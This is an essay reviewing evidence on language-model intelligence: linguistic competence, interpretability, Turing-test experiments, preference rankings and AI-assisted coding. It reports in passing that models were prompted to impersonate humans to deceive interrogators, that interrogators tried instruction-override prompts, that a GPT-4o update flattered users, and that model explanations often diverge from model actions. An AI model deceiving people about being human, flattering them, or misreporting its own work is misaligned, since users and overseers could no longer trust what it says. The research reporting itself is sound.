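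We also know less about the mechanism than Vannacci implies. "Token prediction" describes what the first stage of training rewards, not how the finished network arrives at its predictions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) draws on the scientist David Marr, who thought that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels: the problem the system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers know a language model's parts and its training objective, but little about the procedures it learned. A simple objective doesn't guarantee simple procedures. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which favoured only survival and reproduction yet produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

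Lin likewise accepts that models work by predicting tokens, but considers this an incomplete description of the system because later training and added software also shape what it does. Lin does not think models understand as people do, and warns against both overrating and underrating them.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They mainly argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons, for example, can learn to tell photographs that include people from those that don't, even when the photographs are new to them. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

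Their evidence about language models comes from a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge. The models tended to give confident verdicts in those cases, even when the input included a statement that the matter was uncertain.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers general intelligence from matching verdicts. But Marcus and his co-authors also say that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying process supports abilities such as judgement and error correction, and their own example counts against this. The researchers found the difference by examining *more* behaviour, namely how confident the models were and how they reacted to uncertainty. More tests would expose the pigeon's limits too.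 A match across many varied and difficult tests is therefore better evidence than a match on one narrow task, which shows little.

They also argue that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence in new situations, and that models lack it. They say models struggle with long tasks, react badly to changes in wording and depend on people to set up and correct their work. This standard concerns behaviour, so a model that met it would have general intelligence in their sense, however it worked inside. The claim that models lack this competence could also become outdated as they improve. For example, the reply gives little weight to language models' proofs of open problems listed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems are merely obscure. That objection would not apply to OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, if mathematicians confirm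 it.

A good enough statistical approximation of what an intelligent person would say in unfamiliar situations might require much of the same ability. The reply that statistical approximation is not general intelligence therefore doesn't settle the question, since the word "statistical" describes how a system learned and not what it learned.

### Knowing a language and using it

A more modest rival explanation is that models have learned the form of language with little thought behind it. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by separating two kinds of competence. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, an English speaker knows to use "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. *Functional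 linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

The distinction comes from brain research. Scientists can locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. These areas respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but Mahowald and colleagues report that the areas don't respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, listen to music or understand computer programs.

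Further evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Some critics of the general conclusion think this research relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

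If the brain has separate machinery for language, a machine might acquire something like that machinery and little else. People with aphasia are not themselves counterexamples to the argument from fluency, because it doesn't depend on thought requiring language.

GPT-2, an early language model, could write grammatical sentences without reliably making sense. Asked to continue a sentence about the meaning of life, it wrote that "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but hard to interpret. Mahowald and colleagues compare this with answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are both grammatical and coherent. Models therefore learned grammar before they could reliably make sense, so good grammar is very weak evidence of any further ability.

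Fluency in the sense used here also requires relevance across many subjects, which grammar can't supply. To answer a question about ending a lease, a model needs information about leases and has to apply it. Mahowald and colleagues accept that models learn many abilities besides language, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into writing. In 2024 they judged models' functional competence to be patchy, but one part of it, formal reasoning, has improved a great deal since then, as the olympiad medals show.

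In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the same separation inside five models. They used five tasks that mainly test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word, and five that test its use. In one of the latter, the model is told which object is in which box and must then say what a particular box contains. In another, it must give a year later than 1842.

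For each task, the researchers looked for the model's *circuit*, a small set of internal connections that is enough to perform the task. They found it by intervening on the model. For instance, they gave a model the words "The keys on the cabinet", which call for a plural verb. They then replaced the activity outside a candidate circuit with activity recorded from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for a singular verb. If the model still preferred a plural verb, the circuit contained most of what mattered. They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

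$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here m is the performance of the whole model, m_C is its performance when only the circuit receives the original activity, and m_∅ is its performance on the altered input. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers chose the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85.

They then counted how many connections two circuits shared, as a fraction of all the connections in either circuit. They also tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task. The table gives the median results.

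| Pair of tasks | Shared connections | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

If models had a single language region like the brain's, the formal tasks would share many connections. Pairs of formal tasks share only slightly more than other pairs, so the first comparison gives little support for one. The second comparison does suggest a separation, because circuits generally do better on tasks of their own kind. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The separation became clearer when they repeated the comparison with whole components or individual artificial neurons instead of connections.

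The scores are low even within each kind, so this is weak evidence of two distinct systems. The five models had between two and eight billion weights and no training to follow instructions, and almost every task required only a word or two. Hanna and colleagues expect similar results from models with that training, but they did not test any. Still, their results give some reason to think that a model's good grammar is weak evidence of its ability to reason.

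### Looking inside the models

Other researchers have asked whether networks trained to predict sequences learn anything more general than which words tend to follow which. The best evidence comes from changing something inside a network and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the type used in language models on records of games of Othello, a board game. The records gave the moves but never showed the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers found activity inside it that represented the position on the board. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position. So the network had built a model of the board and was using it to predict legal moves.

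Neel Nanda and colleagues trained an even smaller network to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to zero after 112. At first the network memorised the answers in its training data, like a look-up table, and failed on other sums. After much more of the same training, it answered almost all unseen sums correctly. The researchers examined the network and found that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle, a method that works for any pair of numbers.

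These experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but each network learned only one small, tidy task, so the results don't establish that a chatbot discussing a lease does anything comparable.

Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who traced how patterns of activity for different concepts influence one another as a conversational model produces an answer. The tracing showed that when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, rather than associating the question directly with Austin. Ameisen and colleagues also found that models writing verse pick out possible rhymes before they begin a new line, so a model that produces text one token at a time can still plan several words ahead.

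These results count against the idea that models only repeat familiar phrases. They are far from showing general intelligence, because linking two facts and planning a rhyme are modest achievements. People also have to label and group the patterns by hand, and the method works only on some kinds of prompt. Nobody knows how much of an ordinary conversation models produce this way.

Another method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity. Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained one on the activity of Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, while it processed true and false statements. The probe told clear truths from clear falsehoods 94% of the time. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model sometimes works out whether a statement is true and still gives a wrong answer. But unlike the change to the Othello board, the probe alone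 shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it.

Attempts to explain individual neurons have mostly failed. Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what activates each neuron in GPT-2. The descriptions fitted more than 1,000 neurons well, but not the great majority. One difficulty is that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. These failures are weak evidence for or against intelligence, since a network could have general abilities even if its neurons are hard to describe.

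The experiments by Hanna and colleagues are more informative about how general the mechanisms are. Three of their tasks require a model to keep track of people or objects in a described situation, and the circuits for these tasks share 27% of their connections on average, well above the usual 11%. This suggests that the models have some general mechanisms for following situations. But when the researchers also tested Llama 3 on simple sums, the circuit for arithmetic didn't overlap especially much with the circuit for choosing a later year, although both tasks involve numbers. They did find some components that every task used, but what those components do is still unclear. Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms differ, because separate connections might carry out the same procedure.

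A serious alternative to general intelligence is that a model could consist of a very large number of mechanisms, each of which works on one family of tasks, and be able to do little outside those families. Training on human text would favour such a collection, because each mechanism improves the model's predictions for some of the text. Both this model and a generally intelligent one would converse well about almost anything that people often write about, so a good conversation on those subjects does little to distinguish them. They should differ more on tasks that people have rarely written about, where the collection may have no suitable mechanism and general intelligence would help a system learn what to do.

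## Conversation as a test, and how people judge a speaker

An interrogator trying to catch a speaker out may learn more than someone having a pleasant conversation about familiar subjects. Alan Turing proposed a test with such an interrogator in 1950, and language models have now passed a version of it. How much we can learn from that result depends a good deal on what the interrogators ask.

### Turing's imitation game

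Turing begins with a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both of which claim to be the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the human.

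Turing wanted this game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" hardly occur in Turing's paper outside its title. Turing did predict that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Others later treated the second prediction as a pass mark.

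Turing had demanding questions in mind for the imitation game. He compared it to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. This comes close to testing understanding, because the witness has to say how the change would affect the poem.

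### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program best known for playing a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question. If a user mentioned being unhappy at work, it might ask how long they had been unhappy there. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase, such as a request to go on. It had no information about work or unhappiness, but people confided in it anyway. Researchers now call this tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities the ELIZA effect.

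In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human, in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, since a third of the judges was more than the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. This role, like that of a therapist who answers questions with more questions, makes it more likely that a program with very little ability will seem human.

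ELIZA still persuades some people that it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which players judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of games, GPT-3.5 in 20%, the best version of GPT-4 in 49.7%, and real people in only 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, where the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people.

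In both tests, the interrogator talked to one speaker at a time, so even with a score of 54%, GPT-4 was less convincing than people, who scored higher. The interrogator also had to compare each speaker with an imagined human, and could call every speaker human.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, went back to Turing's arrangement. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

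The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which of the two they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

The machines were ELIZA and three language models. In their basic instructions, Jones and Bergen told the models that they were about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them useful background such as recent news. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had first tried five prompts and seven models, and these two models with this persona had done best.

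A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the person. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, the win rate should be about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
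| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people it competed against. They identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so most were doing more than guessing. This check is useful because a win rate near 50% could also mean that interrogators weren't paying attention and chose at random.

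Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over chance was only marginally significant. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, since Llama 3.1 had won 65% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants. But interrogators still did no better than chance at telling the human from a language model.

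Most interrogators didn't ask the kind of question Turing had in mind. In the five-minute games, 61% of the conversations included small talk and 50% included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and many said they just had a feeling.

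The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them, but few people tried this. Verdicts were also unusually accurate when the interrogator picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. A machine may therefore have to withhold information to pass the test.

### Better judges

Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the system and notices nothing wrong, whereas aggressive probing involves an expert designing questions to expose what the system lacks. The three-party experiment consisted mostly of friendly conversations, even though the interrogators knew that one witness was a machine.

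Results from other large tests have been even more favourable to machines. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game called "Human or Not?" in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to recognise real group discussions among ones written by language models. They succeeded 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier.

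Expert interrogators might be much more accurate. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made interrogators more accurate, but they did not recruit specialists. They suggest that future tests should use experts in AI or psychology, pay interrogators for correct verdicts, let them practise with feedback, or last for hours. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) suggests that the human witness could be an expert programmer. The machine would then have to match a programmer's answers under questioning, and using slang would not help it much.

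An experiment in *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) suggests some of what ordinary judges miss. People and models first read short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding and explained what a character was thinking. The researchers kept only the correct explanations, so that mistakes could not give the author away. Then 3,824 people each read one story with two explanations, one by a person and one by a model, and had to say which was which.

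The researchers measured success with d′, which is zero when a judge is guessing and rises as the judge gets better at telling the human's explanation from the model's. When people had to find the model's explanation, their d′ was 1.36 for pairs with GPT-4 and 0.77 for pairs with GPT-5. When they had to find the human's, it was 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. But when GPT-5 judged the GPT-5 pairs, it scored more than 2 on both tasks.

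GPT-5's explanations still differed from people's. A simple statistical model using twelve features of the text, including punctuation, typing errors and length, identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. People judging the source relied too much on length, which had helped identify GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5.

Zhao and colleagues used written answers rather than live conversation, so their results may not carry over to Turing's game. The results do show that people's failure to notice a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The difference people missed in the study was not a difference in intelligence, since all the explanations were correct. Similarly, a judge who identifies a machine by its flawless typing learns nothing about how well it reasons.

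### What passing measures

The best evidence on what the test measures is that GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. The network had the same knowledge and ability to reason in both conditions, so changing its manner was enough to double its win rate.

Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the result. They argue, fairly, that every machine needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail just by admitting that it was an AI. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be enough to win, because the machine has to seem more human than the actual person in half of its games. That is less convincing, since nobody had coached the person. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they had also played a slangy 19-year-old.

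Systems with very different abilities can also have similar win rates. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona won at nearly the same rate, although GPT-4o can explain a contract or solve an equation and ELIZA can do neither. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Among the systems with the highest win rates, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 finished within four percentage points of each other in the longer games, although GPT-5 is far better at mathematics and programming.

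Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of what people and machines are like. In *Beyond Turing*, a *Communications of the ACM* article that predates these results, Jones described the relevant ability as flexible social intelligence. In the same article, Chollet complained that the test is about deceiving people and has no exact goal.

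Still, to keep up a role for 15 minutes with a stranger who may ask about anything, a model has to follow the conversation, stay consistent and judge what the other person expects. ELIZA's failures show that the test can rule out very weak programs. But Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, passed. Anyone who doubts that it had general intelligence near the human level has to accept that a system can pass without it, so for them the likelihood ratio of a pass can't be much above 1.

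### Why readers supply a mind

The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that when people say something unclearly, they also think it unclearly. *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that readers of ChatGPT assume the inverse, that clear writing must come from clear thinking. The essay points out that this doesn't follow from Tegnér's claim, though it may still be true.

In their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors explained why the inference comes so easily. When people talk, each works out what the other believes and intends, and uses this to interpret the words. Someone who hears "It's cold in here" may close a window, because they have guessed why the speaker said it. Readers do the same with text, so automatically that even when no person chose the words, they find an intention that they supplied themselves.

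This explains why people confided in ELIZA, and why an observer's strong sense that a model understood them is weak evidence that it did. The observer would probably have felt much the same if it hadn't. However, the account doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, since we interpret other people's words by the same process and are usually right. It also can't explain a success that doesn't depend on interpretation, such as a correct answer to a difficult sum.

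Some critics blame the way people write about AI, such as when a journalist says that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Some participants read articles that described language models or recommendation systems in human terms, while others read the same articles without those terms. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other described the mechanisms behind them.

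The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions on questions such as whether AI would replace doctors or escape human control. Another group read articles about the dangers of AI, and their opinions did change, so the method could detect an effect. Repeated exposure over years might still matter. The experiment also tested only descriptions of AI, while Bender's account is about people reading a model's own words.

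In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. People put more trust in answers with longer explanations, though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They were better at judging whether an answer was correct when the explanation expressed doubt in line with the model's internal confidence.

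### How people generalise from one answer

Nobody can ask a model every question, so people judge it from its answers to a few and guess how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies these guesses.

A participant first saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The researchers recorded the change:

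$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

Here f is the model, x is the question the participant was making a forecast about, and x′ is the question whose answer they saw. The first b is the participant's belief after seeing that answer, and the second is their belief before seeing it. Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalisation function* for how people get from the answer to the new belief.

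The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks: 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 22 tasks from a set chosen to be hard for language models. In a pilot study, most random pairs of questions did not change people's minds. People did not, for example, infer anything about arithmetic from an answer about a television sitcom. The researchers then chose more of the pairs that were likely to change people's minds, so the data don't show how often an answer normally does so.

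They next trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict when a person's belief would change. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT rated the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time. A method based only on whether the model being judged had answered correctly would manage 60%. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. Wrong answers had a predicted 46% chance of changing a belief, against 32% for right answers.

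Finally, the researchers compared these predicted beliefs with what eight models could actually do. They gave each forecast a score:

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's predicted belief that it will. A forecast scores well if the person trusts the model where it is right and doubts it where it is wrong. α sets how much the wrong answers count. It corresponds to a person who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1+α), so an α of 1 means a threshold of 50% and an α of 99 means a threshold of 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, which makes 1 a perfect result. The table gives three of the eight models, with Alpaca the smallest and GPT-4 the most capable.

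| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. They doubted GPT-4 slightly less on its errors than they doubted Alpaca on its own, so they would have been slightly more likely to rely on GPT-4 where it failed.

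Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a more capable model could do worse. Suppose two models can answer every arithmetic question. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user works out that the first model is only good for arithmetic, gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 correct answers. The same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so a third of its answers are wrong because the user trusted it too widely. The user may still prefer the second model if errors matter little, but the first is safer if each error could harm a patient.

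Some of the real failures were just as hard to foresee. Llama 2 70B correctly identified which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but got a simple question about right and wrong wrong. A person who answered the first question in each pair correctly would probably have answered the second correctly too.

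The evidence for this finding has limits. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. BERT predicted the beliefs used in the final comparison, and no participant relied on a model for a real task. Participants also saw just one answer before revising their estimate, while a regular user sees hundreds.

The models are also old now, and current ones would get most of these questions right. People may still fail to foresee the errors that remain, because a user who has seen a model succeed a hundred times has little reason to expect the next answer to be wrong. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's generalisations to change as they learn more about the models, so a new survey would have to measure both those generalisations and the models' performance again.

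The argument from fluency relies on a much larger generalisation of this kind, from good conversation to nearly everything else an adult can do.

### Training and ranking by preference

Developers train models on people's preferences between replies, and public rankings use preferences too. The best-known ranking is LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Di Maio and colleagues explain that a visitor enters a request, gets replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast more than 240,000 votes.

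Reward models and rankings commonly turn such choices into scores with the same formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

s_A and s_B are scores for the two replies or the two models, and a computer finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 0.7 gives about 67%.

The formula doesn't separate the reasons for a choice. Suppose that a friendly tone and tidy headings add 0.7 to a reply's score. A reply with both will win about two-thirds of the votes against an equally accurate reply without them, and just as many against a more accurate one if voters can't tell the difference. Training on these votes then makes the friendly tone more common but doesn't reward the accuracy that voters missed.

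In August 2024, the Arena's operators tried to measure this effect. They added terms to the formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, so that a model's score would no longer include them. Length mattered most. Some smaller models fell in the ranking after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment also removes some real quality along with the style, because a longer reply is sometimes longer for a good reason.

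OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check.

Preferences still have some value, because voters notice many mistakes and a model that often talked nonsense would not rank highly. But developers have partly selected current models for replies that people like, and people like replies that seem knowledgeable. A conversation is therefore likely to impress an observer even if the model is less capable than it seems.

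## What writing code shows, and what it leaves to the human partner

Readers may find more sense in a text than is there, but a computer runs a program exactly as written. Charm and confidence therefore help a model much less in programming than in conversation. But developers can train models on programming more easily than on most other skills, and a person often helps the model write the code.

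### Why working code is stronger evidence than talk

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that splits a restaurant bill among friends who ordered different things. They can test it on an old receipt. Leaving the tip out of one calculation gives a wrong total, and a misspelt variable name may crash the program. A slip of the same size in conversation would often go unnoticed. A system without the necessary abilities is therefore less likely to produce a working program than a pleasant chat, so a working program is stronger evidence of those abilities.

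Long programs also have to be consistent. If one file stores dates in a certain format, fifty others may rely on it, and a programmer who changes the format has to update them all. Unlike a short conversation, a large program that works is evidence that whoever wrote it kept track of many such decisions.

However, a program may run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A working program also doesn't show that the model's explanation of it is right. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared what models did with how they explained it in two technical tasks, compiler optimisation (making programs run faster by changing how they are translated into machine instructions) and choosing the settings for a machine-learning system.

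The rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations when the available measurements revealed little about the underlying causes, but 30 points lower when the measurements revealed more. The explanations were coherent in both cases. The exact gaps mean little because the comparison covered only two kinds of work and had a wide margin of error, but an explanation that comes with working code still needs a separate check.

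### Why skill at programming may not carry over

The internet is full of code, much of it with documentation and discussion, and developers also reward models for writing programs that pass tests. Chollet's point about Deep Blue therefore also applies to coding, but less strongly, because programming is much broader than chess. Someone who writes payroll software, for example, has to know something about tax as well as code.

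Automatic checking also helps when people use the model. If a model solves a type of problem on one attempt in five, the attempts are independent, and the tests correctly identify a working solution, then ten attempts will include at least one correct solution about 89% of the time. Someone who sees only the program that passed will think the model is much more reliable than it is. Legal briefs have no such test, so a model with the same success rate there would produce a bad draft four times in five.

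An early experiment used a task that suited AI coding tools very well. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, give the speedup as 56%, but object that the task probably resembled a great deal of the model's training data and that participants could see the tests their program had to pass.

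Researchers can reduce the role of recall by posing the same problem in a different programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) did this with 80 problems and five "esoteric" languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has at least 340 times as much Python code as code in any of these languages. Models solved all 80 problems in mainstream languages, but the best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%, and a few worked examples in the prompt added only 0.8 percentage points.

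The models evidently could solve the problems but couldn't write the solutions in languages they had rarely seen. They mostly failed to write valid programs in the rarest languages, while their programs in the others were usually valid but had the wrong logic. This counts against the idea that models have a general programming ability that transfers easily to any language. But the gap makes them look further behind people than they are, because an experienced Python programmer would also write Brainfuck slowly and badly. A fair comparison would give the person and the model the same manual and the same time to practise. The scores date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

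Programmers can try a gentler test themselves by telling a model that two common functions have swapped names, so that the one that printed text now measures its length and vice versa, and then asking for a short program. A careful person can follow this rule after hearing it once, but a model that mostly reproduces familiar code will tend to go back to the usual names.

There is also evidence of models working out things they probably couldn't have recalled. One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick's newsletter, describes a request for Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. This is one example that Mollick chose to publish,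 but it is hard to explain as recall.

### Who does what in a programming session

In pair programming, two people share a screen, and one types while the other watches for mistakes and thinks ahead. GitHub described Copilot as an "AI pair programmer", and newer tools can do nearly all the typing. To see what may be left for the person, suppose a dental surgery's software is sending some patients their reminders at three in the morning, and a developer works with a model to fix it.

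1. The developer decides that reminders should arrive at 9 a.m. where the patient is, not where the surgery is.
2. The developer gives the model the relevant files and mentions that the older bookings use the surgery's time. Nothing in the files says so, but a former colleague once explained it.
3. The model finds the faulty calculation, rewrites it, adds tests and runs them. One test fails, so it corrects the code and runs them again.
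4. The tests pass and the model reports that the job is done. The developer notices that the change would mark thousands of old reminders as unsent, so patients would receive them again.
5. The model fixes this within a minute and explains the fix clearly.
6. The developer tries the program on a copy of the real bookings and decides to release it.

Without the developer's contributions in steps 2 and 4, the program would have passed its tests but annoyed thousands of people. An observer might overlook these contributions, because each took only a sentence and the model wrote every line of code, and conclude that the model could have done the job alone. People can also give the model too little credit. A developer who typed "still broken, try again" four times may remember solving the problem, although the model found the cause.

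To separate the model's contribution from the developer's, researchers can give the model to someone who can't program, or have the developer do the same job without it. An expert can get a good program out of a fairly weak model by correcting its mistakes, so a good program from an expert's session is weak evidence of the model's general intelligence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same program would be much better evidence if it came from one vague request by someone who couldn't have corrected anything.

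Another of Mollick's projects shows how much may still depend on the person. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an enjoyable website. The model did the research, design, writing and coding, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also gave confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether such a fault is a weakness in the model or his own failure to say what he wanted.

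### Measuring how much the model helps

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. On average, the developers had worked for five years on their projects, which were large and had strict standards. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most of those who could used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. The main result was the percentage change in the time a task took:

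$$S = \frac{T_{1}}{T_{0}} - 1$$

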